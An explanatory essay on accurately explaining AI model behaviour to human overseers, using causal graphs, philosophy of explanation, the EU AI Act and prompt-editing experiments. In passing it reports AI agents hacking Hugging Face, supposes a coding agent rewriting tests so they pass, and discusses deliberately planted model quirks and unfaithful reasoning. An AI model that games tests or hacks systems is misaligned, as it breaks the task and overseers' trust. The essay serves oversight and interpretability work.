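# Explaining an AI model's behaviour to human overseers without misstating what caused what

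## The order of telling and the order of causes

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of why the model produced its output. Its reader is often an overseer, a person who must approve, correct, audit or stop an AI system. Overseers include developers, the doctors or bankers who operate a system, the auditors who check it and the officials who can order it shut down. Few of them can work out the causes on their own. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, turns text into more text by arithmetic on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer.

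Overseers differ in what they know and what they want. *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, a 2025 paper on explainable AI (XAI) by Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, describes developers as knowing a lot about the technology but little about the field where the system will work. It describes operators, such as doctors, as having the opposite mix, and places auditors in the middle on both counts. A developer wants to debug the model, a doctor wants support for a decision, and an auditor wants to assess fairness and compliance, so an explanation that suits one may be useless to another.

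All of them act on what they read, though. Under the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system. A wrong explanation leads them to use these powers in the wrong place. After OpenAI's agents had spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two people from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to form their own understanding of what the agents had done, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A countermeasure aimed at the wrong cause may leave the behaviour in place. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent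 root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address its root causes.

### Causes as arrows

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which the knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together control the flame, and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. The flame is a mediator, a factor through which a cause (the knob) acts on its effect (the meat). Whether an arrow counts as direct depends on which factors the graph includes. A graph that leaves out the gas level and the flame can have an arrow straight from the knob to the meat and still be true.

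Interventions give the arrows their meaning. An intervention changes one factor on purpose, while holding the rest fixed as far as possible, to see what else changes. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the knob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the flame. The meat cooks differently, but the knob doesn't move. An intervention's effects travel only in the direction of the arrows, so a person who can intervene can find out which way an arrow points.

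Without an intervention, it is easy to mistake two effects of a common cause for a cause and its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of air pressure. A fall in pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm. The needle moves first and the storm tends to follow, but turning the needle by hand does not cause a storm. Even this test can mislead if the experimenter checks the pressure first and sets the needle to match, because storms will still follow low readings. The change has to be "surgical", so that any change in the storm could only have come through the needle.

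### Choosing, ordering, and saying what produced what

The order of telling (the sequence in which an explanation mentions things) can change without changing the causal order (which factors produced which others). Someone explaining a collapsed ceiling in January might say that the heating failed, so a pipe froze, so it burst, so the ceiling came down. They could also start from the end and say that the ceiling came down because a pipe burst, the pipe burst because it had frozen, and it froze because the heating had failed. Both explanations give each event the same cause, so anyone who hears either one knows to see to the heating before the next frost.

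The sentence "the heating failed because the ceiling came down" reverses cause and effect. Plaster might conceivably have landed on the boiler, but that would be a different accident, and the owner would need different evidence for it and a different repair.

An explainer has three separate jobs. Selection is deciding which causes to mention. The owner can leave out the heating when talking to the plasterer, but should mention it to the insurer. Sequence is deciding what to mention first. Direction is stating which factor caused which.

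The order in which events are told can suggest what caused what. "The needle dropped, and then the storm came" is true and follows the order of events, but it leaves out the fall in air pressure that caused both. A listener who knows nothing about barometers may well conclude that the needle caused the storm, though the speaker never said so. Ordinary English has no mark for such an omission, but causal graphs do. Under the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who leaves a common cause out of a graph joins its two effects with a double-headed arrow.

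### Reasoning that comes first on the page

Many language models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the answer. The model then computes its answer from all the text so far, including the question and the reasoning, so the answer can depend directly on the question and only a little on the reasoning. The text looks just like a person thinking a matter through and then concluding, so readers can make the barometer mistake of assuming that the reasoning produced the answer because it came first.

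A model writes its reasoning before its answer, "but this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one" (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). Reasoning is post-hoc when the model has in effect settled on its answer internally before writing the reasoning. How often that happens seems to depend on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that models seldom followed errors planted in their reasoning on easy problems and followed them far more often on hard ones.

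### A planted hint

Suppose a model faces a multiple-choice question whose right answer is C, with the added line "A professor thinks the answer is B." Researchers like such hints because they know exactly what they added. A single run proves little, since a model's output varies from one run to the next. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. Imagine an experimenter who does the same, then runs a third batch in which she keeps the hint but deletes the written reasoning before the model answers. All the figures for her experiment are invented.

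| What the model has in front of it when it answers | Runs ending in B, out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question, hint, its own reasoning | 80 |
| Question, its own reasoning, no hint | 20 |
| Question, hint, reasoning deleted | 78 |

In the graph, arrows run from the hint to the written reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from the hint directly to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, draw almost the same graph for real experiments. They call the hint's effect indirect when it works through the reasoning and direct when it bypasses the reasoning.

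Removing the hint lowers the count from 80 to 20, while removing the reasoning lowers it only to 78. The hint's direct effect on the answer is therefore enough to account for nearly the whole change. The hint probably also leads the reasoning to argue for B, though the experimenter would have to check this against what the model writes without the hint. If so, the hint causes both the reasoning and the answer, roughly as a drop in air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm.

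With 100 runs in a batch, chance makes each gap uncertain by about 11 points either way. The gap of 60 is plainly real, but the reasoning could still have made a modest contribution despite the gap of only 2. The experimenter should also run a batch with neither hint nor reasoning. If the model answered B 60 times there, deleting the reasoning would itself be pushing it towards B, and the 78 would be poor evidence about the hint.

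Deleting the reasoning shows only that the model can do without it. In ordinary runs, the hint may still influence the answer through the reasoning, and act directly only when the reasoning is gone. To check, researchers can move reasoning written under the hint into a copy of the question that has no hint. Macar and colleagues found that such transplants do raise the share of hinted answers, which supports this possibility.

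Overseers usually ask about a single run. Without the hint, the model picks B in 20 runs out of 100, so about 20 of the 80 hinted runs that ended in B would probably have done so anyway, assuming the hint never pushes the model away from B. For any one of those 80 runs, there is about a three in four chance that the hint caused the answer. An honest explanation of one answer therefore needs to say that the hint "probably" caused it, though an explanation of the whole batch can omit that word.

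Now two people write the result up for an overseer. One of them writes:

> The model usually answered B. It gave reasons for B, but it chose B almost as often when we deleted those reasons. It mostly stopped choosing B when we removed a line in the question that hinted at B, so that hint was the main cause.

The other writes:

> The question came with a hint. The model then worked through the options step by step, and its reasoning led it to B.

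The account that ends with the hint presents events out of chronological order but identifies the main cause correctly. The account that ends with the reasoning is chronological and mentions all three factors, including the hint, but it gets the main cause wrong, which is the one point the overseer will act on. After reading it, she may check the reasoning, find it tidy and approve. Or, if she dislikes B, she may try to repair the reasoning, even though deleting it entirely changes the count by only two. An overseer who knows about the hint removes such lines from the questions, and the count drops to 20.

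In *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues define an explanation as evidence from the model together with the meaning people attach to it. By that definition, the two writers had the same evidence, the three counts, but gave it different meanings.

### Convincing and correct

Readers may well prefer the misleading account because it is shorter and describes the model doing what a sensible person would do. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly represents how the model came to its output, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

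The usual reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg credit earlier writers with the terms and complain that the field of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, kept conflating the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst thing that judge could receive.

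Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights the parts of the input that supposedly led to its output, but picks random meaningful words whenever the output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

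Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation only approximates what the model did, so it loses information, and a critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behaviour. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

This bears on a dispute over hints. Suppose the model's chain of thought never mentions the professor. A common test counts this as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that the text may be only incomplete, not unfaithful, because any short account of so much computation has to leave things out, and the reasoning can carry part of the hint's influence without naming it. They seem right that silence about the hint does not prove that the stated reasoning had no effect on the answer. But that is little help to an overseer if the omitted factor is the one she could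 have removed.

Explainers have to fit their accounts to the reader somewhat, because no overseer wants every cause, and one with a minute to decide wants the decisive cause first. The barometer sentence implied a false causal direction through omission and word order alone, so changing the selection or sequence of causes can misstate their direction, even though selection and sequence look like the natural things to adjust while leaving direction alone. Some philosophers also tie causation itself to what an agent could bring about, which makes even direction less obviously independent of the people involved. Which of the three may an explainer fit to the audience, and what does the overseer lose each time?

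## What the audience may decide and what it may not

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an audience sometimes decides even the direction of an explanation, meaning which fact explains which, and nobody has made a better case for this idea. He thought philosophers were wrong to treat explanation as a relation between only a theory and a fact, because it also depends on the context in which somebody asks.

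Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Three things determine which question a person is asking:

- The topic is the fact to explain, for example that an electrical conductor is warped.
- The contrast class is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind, with the topic among them. She may wonder why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape.
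- The relevance relation is the kind of reason she is after. She may want the events that led up to the warping, or the standing conditions that allowed them to have that effect. If she thinks the warp is deliberate, she may want to know what it does for the power station.

For van Fraassen, an answer to a why-question has the form "the topic, in contrast to the alternatives, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic is true, the alternatives are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the way the asker meant. The word "because" signals only that relevance, so whether the answer is about causes depends on whether the asker wants causes.

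He illustrates this with a story. A guest is having tea on a French terrace when a tower's shadow reaches his chair, and he asks why the shadow must be so long. His host, the Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old by then. The shadow's length follows from that height, the position of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the servants know better. She says the Chevalier had murdered a maid he loved and vowed that at every sunset a shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love, so he had to build the tower tall enough to do that.

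At tea the tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but before morning the explanation has reversed. Both directions fit the geometry, since anyone who knows the sun's angle can work out either length from the other. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, quotes van Fraassen's conclusion that if relevance depends on context, a change of context can at least sometimes reverse which thing explains which. If that holds for AI models too, an overseer's interests could settle whether a model's reasoning explains its answer or the other way round.

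### A wish for a shadow

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had put no limit on the relevance relation, and that without one any truth can explain any other. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) recount Kitcher and Salmon's example in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the kind of reason she wants is "astral influence". A true description of where the stars and planets stood that day is then a relevant answer.

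Lloyd and Anderson think this misreads van Fraassen, and Cani agrees. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first narrows the candidates, and the asker's interests then determine which of the remaining ones matter. Astrology isn't accepted science, so van Fraassen would refuse the Kennedy question, just as Kitcher and Salmon would.

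That answers the Kennedy example, but it has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that the theory now relies mostly on accepted science to separate explanations from everything else. It then gives little guidance when scientists accept a claim as true but disagree about whether it explains anything. This often happens in research on language models. Two researchers can agree on every word a model wrote before its answer and still disagree about whether those words explain the answer. Telling them to use whatever relation their field accepts won't help, because that is what they disagree about.

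Kitcher and Salmon also replied that the Chevalier's wish for a shadow of that length, which he had before the tower was built, explains the tower's height, and the shadow's actual length does not. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from the wish to the height and another from the height to the shadow. Interventions support this. Floodlights on the terrace would remove the shadow without changing the tower's height. If the Chevalier had declared his love on a nearer terrace, he could have built a shorter tower.

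The housemaid adds a cause that her employer had left out, but she doesn't reverse the direction of causation. She also contradicts him, because he says the Queen's age fixed the tower's height and she says his vow did. At most one of them has the main reason right, and the guest's interests can't settle which. A defender of van Fraassen can still say that the maid is giving the tower's purpose, and that purposes explain in their own way. That may be true, but a guest who wanted a sunnier terrace would still have to alter the tower, since trying to alter the shadow itself wouldn't work.

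### A model that acts "in order to" score well

People sometimes explain an AI model's action by a result that came after it. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. Somebody reports, "It changed the tests in order to get a high score." The high score came after the change, so it cannot have caused the change. Something earlier did, and there are at least two candidates.

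One possible cause of the model's edit to the tests is information in the current run. The instructions may have mentioned a score, and the model may have used that information to arrive at the edit. The other possible cause is training. Similar edits may have earned high scores then, and training may have strengthened whatever in the model produced them. In that case, the model might rewrite tests even when nothing in its input mentions a score.

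The sentence with "in order to" fits both histories, but they need different fixes. If the mention of a score is the cause, deleting it should stop the edits. If training is the cause, deleting the mention will do little, and the developer has to change how she trains the model. METR asked whether particular training runs reinforced the Hugging Face agents' misbehaviour, which is a question about the second kind of history. Both causes may also act together. Telling them apart requires interventions, which the next section covers.

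In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis reads "We have lungs because they keep us alive" charitably. He says it is true if it means that lungs came from some process that tends to produce life-sustaining organs. The sentence doesn't specify whether that process was evolution or creation. Saying that a model did something "in order to" reach a goal likewise gives an overseer some information about the causes, though not much. A writer who uses the phrase should also explain how the goal came to influence the run, or admit that nobody knows yet.

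### One history, many parts

Lewis's account of explanation fits the overseer's situation better than van Fraassen's. He says that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. That history is enormous. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and another car coming the other way, and each of those has causes of its own. One person says the cause was the tyre, another the drink, and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis thinks all three can accept the same history while differing over which part matters for their purposes.

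Van Fraassen argued that different explanations of the same fatal crash have no common core. A doctor attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, reply that all four are citing parts of a single causal model, and that each picks the part their listeners can use. The choice depends on what the listeners need, not on the speaker's profession. If the doctor had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, it would not help to describe the internal injuries.

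On Lewis's view, the audience decides which part of an event's causal history to hear about and in how much detail. A true explanation can still fail its audience because it tells them what they already know, answers a question nobody asked, is disorganized, or leaves an earlier misunderstanding uncorrected. But Lewis thinks a false explanation gains no merit at all from being what the audience hopes to hear. He imagines a man who thinks a good explanation of any event must reveal the doings of the CIA. We should tell him whether the CIA was involved, since that is what he wants to know, even if he hopes for a different answer. Likewise, an overseer who suspects that a hostile user manipulated the model deserves an answer about hostile users, even if there weren't any.

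Some philosophers don't accept that all explanations of events are causal. An overseer has less reason to care about that dispute, because she is reading to decide whether to change something.

### Rather than what?

The most practical way to choose a part of the causal history is to ask a contrast question, a why-question that states its alternative. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The answer is that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it isn't part of the answer because it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

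Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews the psychology and philosophy of explanation for AI researchers. A main finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, even when they don't say what the alternative is. An explainer who guesses the wrong alternative will answer a different question from the one asked, even if the answer is true.

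Take the model that answered B after a line in the question said a professor favoured B. The hint explains why it answered B so much more often than it did without that line. Now suppose last month's version of the model was given the same hint and mostly answered C. The hint alone can't explain why the new version answers B when the old one answered C, because both versions had it. The difference must come from something that changed between them, perhaps the training. Both explanations can be true together, and they fit on one causal graph.

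This makes van Fraassen's claim that explanation depends on context much less mysterious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, such dependence sometimes disappears once the context is spelled out. "Why is the conductor bent?" has different good answers for different people. But if the question is "Why is this conductor bent while those are straight?", whether an answer accounts for the difference is arguably an objective matter. A thoroughgoing pragmatist has to say that some dependence on context remains however much we spell out. The tower example doesn't show that, because the shadow is no longer a candidate once we ask what caused the tower's height.

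Some contrast questions have no good answer. Cani retells van Fraassen's example of paresis, a disease that strikes only a few people with untreated syphilis. In the example, John rather than his brothers got paresis because he had syphilis and they didn't. But the medical knowledge in the example doesn't explain why John got it rather than all the other people with untreated syphilis, so van Fraassen would reject that question. Lewis makes a similar point about chance. We can explain why a chance event happened by describing what led up to it, but not why it happened rather than the alternative, since the same history could have led to either.

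Overseers often ask questions like this about language models. In the invented experiment, 80 of the 100 hinted runs ended in B. Someone may ask why one run ended in B and the next did not, though both began from identical text. If the runs differed only in the random draws by which the model picks its words, nothing in the question or the hint can explain the different endings. An explainer may be able to point to the word where the two runs diverged. She should then say that the rest was chance, and not search the transcript for a better story.

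### What an explanation is worth to a listener

Lewis lists ways an explanation can fail its audience but gives no measure of how badly. Harding and colleagues build one from a linguistic model of conversation, in which a speaker chooses her words by predicting what the listener will do with them. They combine this model with the idea that explanations help people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

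Their account needs a few definitions, given here in a slightly simplified form:

- The listener knows that some fact is true but is unsure of its causes. He has in mind a set of possible situations, each with its own causal graph, and he gives each situation *w* a probability, Prior(*w*).
- The message *m*, "the fact holds because of X", is true in just those situations where X actually contributed to the fact.
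- When a listener who takes words literally hears *m*, he drops every situation in which *m* is false and scales up the others in proportion, so that their probabilities again add up to 1.
- The listener has a decision to make. Each action *a* earns a reward R(*a*, *w*) that depends on which situation is the real one. He picks the action with the highest expected reward.
- The goodness of the message is the reward he really gets after hearing it, minus the reward he would have got without it.

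Two overseers, Ana and Ben, know that the model answered B and want it to stop giving that answer. Each has time for one fix, either removing the hint or repairing the model's written reasoning. Each considers three possibilities: B depends on the hint alone, so only removing the hint works; B depends on the reasoning alone, so only repairing the reasoning works; or B needs both, so either fix works. A fix that works earns 1 point and a fix that doesn't earns 0. B actually depends on the hint alone. Ana strongly suspects the reasoning and Ben strongly suspects the hint. The numbers are again invented.

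| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for hint alone / reasoning alone / both | 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Fix chosen with no explanation | Repair the reasoning | Remove the hint |
| Points earned | 0 | 1 |
| Beliefs after "because of the hint" | 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.89 / 0 / 0.11 |
| Fix chosen after the explanation | Remove the hint | Remove the hint |
| Points earned | 1 | 1 |
| Goodness of the explanation | 1 | 0 |

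Before hearing the explanation, Ana thinks that repairing the reasoning has a 0.9 chance of working (0.8 plus 0.1) and that removing the hint has a 0.2 chance. The explanation rules out "reasoning alone", so the other two possibilities rise from 0.1 to 0.5 each. Ana is now certain that removing the hint will work and gives repairing the reasoning only an even chance, so she switches to removing the hint. Ben would have removed the hint anyway, so the same true explanation does not improve his decision.

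If the writer falsely tells them both "because of the reasoning", Ana carries on with the repair she had planned and earns 0, as she would have without any explanation. Ben changes his mind, repairs the reasoning and also earns 0, where he would have earned 1. The goodness of the false sentence is 0 for Ana and −1 for Ben. Ana may well prefer it to the true one, because it matches what she already believed.

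The sentence's value depended on who heard it, but its truth did not, because neither Ana's beliefs nor Ben's could make the reasoning the cause of B.

Harding and colleagues use the same framework to show how a listener's knowledge affects which of two real causes to mention. A house with a thatched roof burns down in a drought, and both the thatch and the drought were necessary for the fire. A neighbour may be wondering whether to replace his own thatch or whether to move somewhere wetter, and the speaker doesn't know which. If the neighbour knows nothing about the causes of fires, the two causes are equally useful to mention. If he already knows that drought was a cause, mentioning the thatch is more useful. Earlier formal accounts simply required an explanation to tell the listener something new, but here that preference follows from the speaker trying to be useful.

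An explanation can also be useful when it names a cause the listener already knows. In another of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet his friend Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether the forgotten birthday is another. When a mutual friend tells him "because you were late", he learns that the birthday didn't matter, since otherwise she would have mentioned it. Overseers are likely to reason the same way. If a developer thinks the writer is competent and the account never mentions the training data, the developer will conclude that the training data played no part. The writer's freedom to select causes is therefore limited, because leaving out something that bears on the reader's decision implies that it doesn't matter.

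Sometimes the writer has no idea what the reader will decide, as with a public incident report. For that case, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener picks one factor to change and wins if the change would have altered the outcome. Suppose one house in ten has thatch, eight summers in ten are dry, and a fire needs both. Changing the roof matters whenever the summer is dry, which is 80% of the time. Changing the weather matters only for thatched houses, which are 10% of the total, so the thatch is the better cause to mention. If either factor alone could start a fire, the figures would be 20% for the roof and 90% for the weather, and the dry weather would be the better choice. This matches experiments in which people cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed both, and the usual one when either was enough.

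The account has a weakness for anyone supervising an AI system, because it judges an explanation by its results, and a lie can produce good ones. A writer could falsely tell Ana that an attacker had planted the hint. She would remove it and earn her point, but then spend a week looking for the attacker. The formula would score this explanation lower only if it also counted her decisions during that week. Since a writer can rarely list all of an overseer's later decisions, it is safer to require that explanations be true and use the measure only to choose among them.

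### Overseer, decision, contrast

Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson took a similar position on medical AI in *Explanatory pragmatism* (2022). They proposed judging how explainable a system is relative to an audience, a purpose and a context, while keeping one underlying definition of explainability. They thought this could also help people who disagree about whether a system is explainable enough to see when they disagree about what the explanation is for, and to argue about that openly.

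Before choosing which causes to mention, the writer of an explanation should name the overseer, then the decision she has to make, and then the contrast question whose answer would help her make it.

A hypothetical company uses a language model to score job applications. It automatically rejects applications that score below 60, though a recruiter can overrule any rejection. One applicant, who had taken two years away from work, scored 52. Tests show that she would have scored 68 without the break. The developer had recently trained the model on the company's past hiring decisions, in which people with career breaks were seldom hired. Since then, the model has given lower scores to applicants with such breaks. In the causal graph, the past decisions lead to the model's tendency to lower these scores, that tendency and the applicant's break lead to her score, and her score and the cut-off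 lead to the rejection.

| Overseer | Decision | Contrast question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to retrain the model | Why does this version mark down career breaks when the last one didn't? | We added past hiring decisions to the training, and people with breaks seldom got the job. |
| Operator (the recruiter) | Whether to overrule this rejection | Why did this application fall below the cut-off rather than above it? | The break lowered the score from 68 to 52, and the cut-off is 60. |
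| Auditor | Whether the company may go on using the tool | Why does it reject people with breaks more often than equally experienced people without them? | Past hiring decisions taught the model to score breaks down, and the cut-off turns low scores into rejections. |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Whether to challenge the result | Why did the company reject me rather than interview me? | The tool scored you below its cut-off, mainly because of your break, and the recruiter let the rejection stand. |

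The developers, operators and auditors in Dhar and colleagues' paper differed in what they knew and wanted. Unlike all of them, the applicant has no control over the system. Her decision is about the company, so she needs to know what the people did as well as what the model did.

A writer can check the four answers by trying to fit them all onto one causal graph, and these four fit. If the recruiter's version had said that the model scored the application low because it was going to be rejected, it would have contradicted the other three, and nothing about recruiters would have justified that.

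The question needs checking as well. Van Fraassen says a why-question arises only if what we already accept implies that its topic is true and its alternatives are false. The auditor's question assumes that the tool rejects people with breaks more often than equally experienced people without them. If it doesn't, the right response is to correct the auditor, because answering the question as asked would reinforce the mistake.

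It also matters that an overseer asks a question because she has a decision to make. The recruiter's contrast question has a short, accurate answer that is entirely about the applicant's CV. But he has to decide whether to overrule the rejection, and his question is too narrow for that, because he should also know that the model learned to penalise career breaks from the company's old decisions. The company might prefer the narrow question, since it draws attention to the applicant rather than to the company, as the auditor's question does. An overseer may choose her question, but a writer who can see that a different one bears on her decision should tell her so.

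### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act also divides these duties by audience. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that the deployer, the organisation that uses it, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to override and stop it, understand its capacities and limits, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

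Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

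Most of this is not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its starting date of 2 August 2026 seems unchanged. But it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for classing them are apparently among those postponed, so an applicant who relied on it today might not succeed.

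None of the three articles mentions causal graphs, but Article 86 comes close to requiring one, because describing a system's role in a procedure means saying what the system caused and what people caused. Suppose the company told the applicant that "a recruiter made the final decision, with support from an AI tool", but that recruiter had never overruled a score. Each word of the statement might be defensible, but the applicant would still be misled about what caused her rejection.

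## Finding what caused the behaviour

An overseer who asks what caused a model's behaviour may want to know what in the input triggered it, what inside the model turned that input into the output, or what in training disposed the model to behave that way. People easily confuse these questions because "Why did it do that?" can mean any of the three.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with an answer to each question. The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been deliberately trained to mention chocolate in recipes, even where chocolate didn't belong. When someone asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The trigger was apparently just that the question was about cooking. Inside the model, components that respond to recipes in general, such as ones for herbs, pushed directly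 towards "chocolate". Training had most likely created those connections.

On a causal graph, the training and the question are separate causes. Training sets the model's weights, the fixed numbers it computes with. The weights and the question together produce the activity inside the model, and both affect the answer through that activity, which is the mediator. All three explanations can therefore be true at once. As with the coding agent that rewrote its tests, each supports a different fix and needs a different kind of experiment.

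### Editing the input

The trigger is the easiest of the three to find, because anyone who can run the model can change its prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the job with a procedure they call CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), partly in order to test interpretability tools. They ran it mostly on real conversations between users and chatbots, so nobody had planted the causes in advance. It has four steps:

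1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the 30 responses and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour. The wording of that question then stays fixed.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects a fresh batch of responses. Another model answers the yes/no question for every response, which shows how far the rate of the behaviour has moved.
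4. A judge, also an AI model, reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

Fixing the question early stops the agent from redefining the behaviour after it has seen the results. The judge works separately from the agent, but both were the same Claude model in the main evaluation runs, so they may miss the same things.

The researchers derive claims from the experiments that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points, count it as false if the rate moved by at most 15, and discard it otherwise. With 30 responses in a batch, chance can shift a mid-range rate by about 25 points, so a 50-point change is hard to attribute to chance. A change of 15 points or less makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

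*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the procedure with only 10 responses per batch and cut-offs of 50 and 10 points, so a single response can cause a 10-point change. That may be acceptable for training data, where errors can average out over thousands of examples, but an overseer judging one behaviour should use larger batches.

A thorough investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, and a lighter version with 10 responses per batch cost about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study.

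### Why Gemma gets the range wrong

One investigation concerned Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user had asked it to explain a 50-line animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, not from 2 to 9 as Gemma stated. `Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so multiplying it by 10 gives a number from 0 to just under 10. `Math.floor` rounds that down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. The programmer chose misleading names, since the function can return values above its "max".

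Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed `max` and `min` as `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, Gemma misstated it in 1 of 30. This drop of 83 percentage points is well over the 50 that the researchers require. The names therefore matter, but this edit alone doesn't show what about them matters, so the agent ran further experiments.

| What the agent changed | Responses that misstate the range |
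|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| `max` and `min` became `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` changed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` changed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Both changed, to `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Both changed, to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Both changed, to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Added a comment explaining what the two parameters do | 73% |
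| Asked Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The pairs of names that produce the error all suggest the limits of a range. Gemma can do the arithmetic, since it gets the range right 97% of the time with neutral names. Renaming alone doesn't seem to make it read the code more carefully, because the new names `upper` and `lower` still produce the error more than half the time. Descriptive names don't cause trouble in general either, since `multiplier` and `offset` are descriptive and mostly harmless.

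Neither `max` nor `min` raises the error rate much by itself. The high rate occurs only when both are present, just as the fire in the earlier example required both the thatch and the drought. A programmer could therefore prevent the error by renaming either one.

The remaining experiments didn't change the names. Gemma makes the mistake just as often without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script isn't the cause. Adding a comment that explains what the parameters do lowers the rate by only 14 points, which means missing information isn't the main problem either.

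The agent also considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful. It marked this idea as refuted because Gemma still misstated the range 43% of the time when asked to look for bugs. That verdict seems too strong, since the rate fell by 44 points, which is between the researchers' cut-offs for a false claim and a true one. The request may simply make Gemma check the code more carefully, but the experiment can't rule out some reluctance to criticise. The names are clearly the main trigger, but they may not be the only one.

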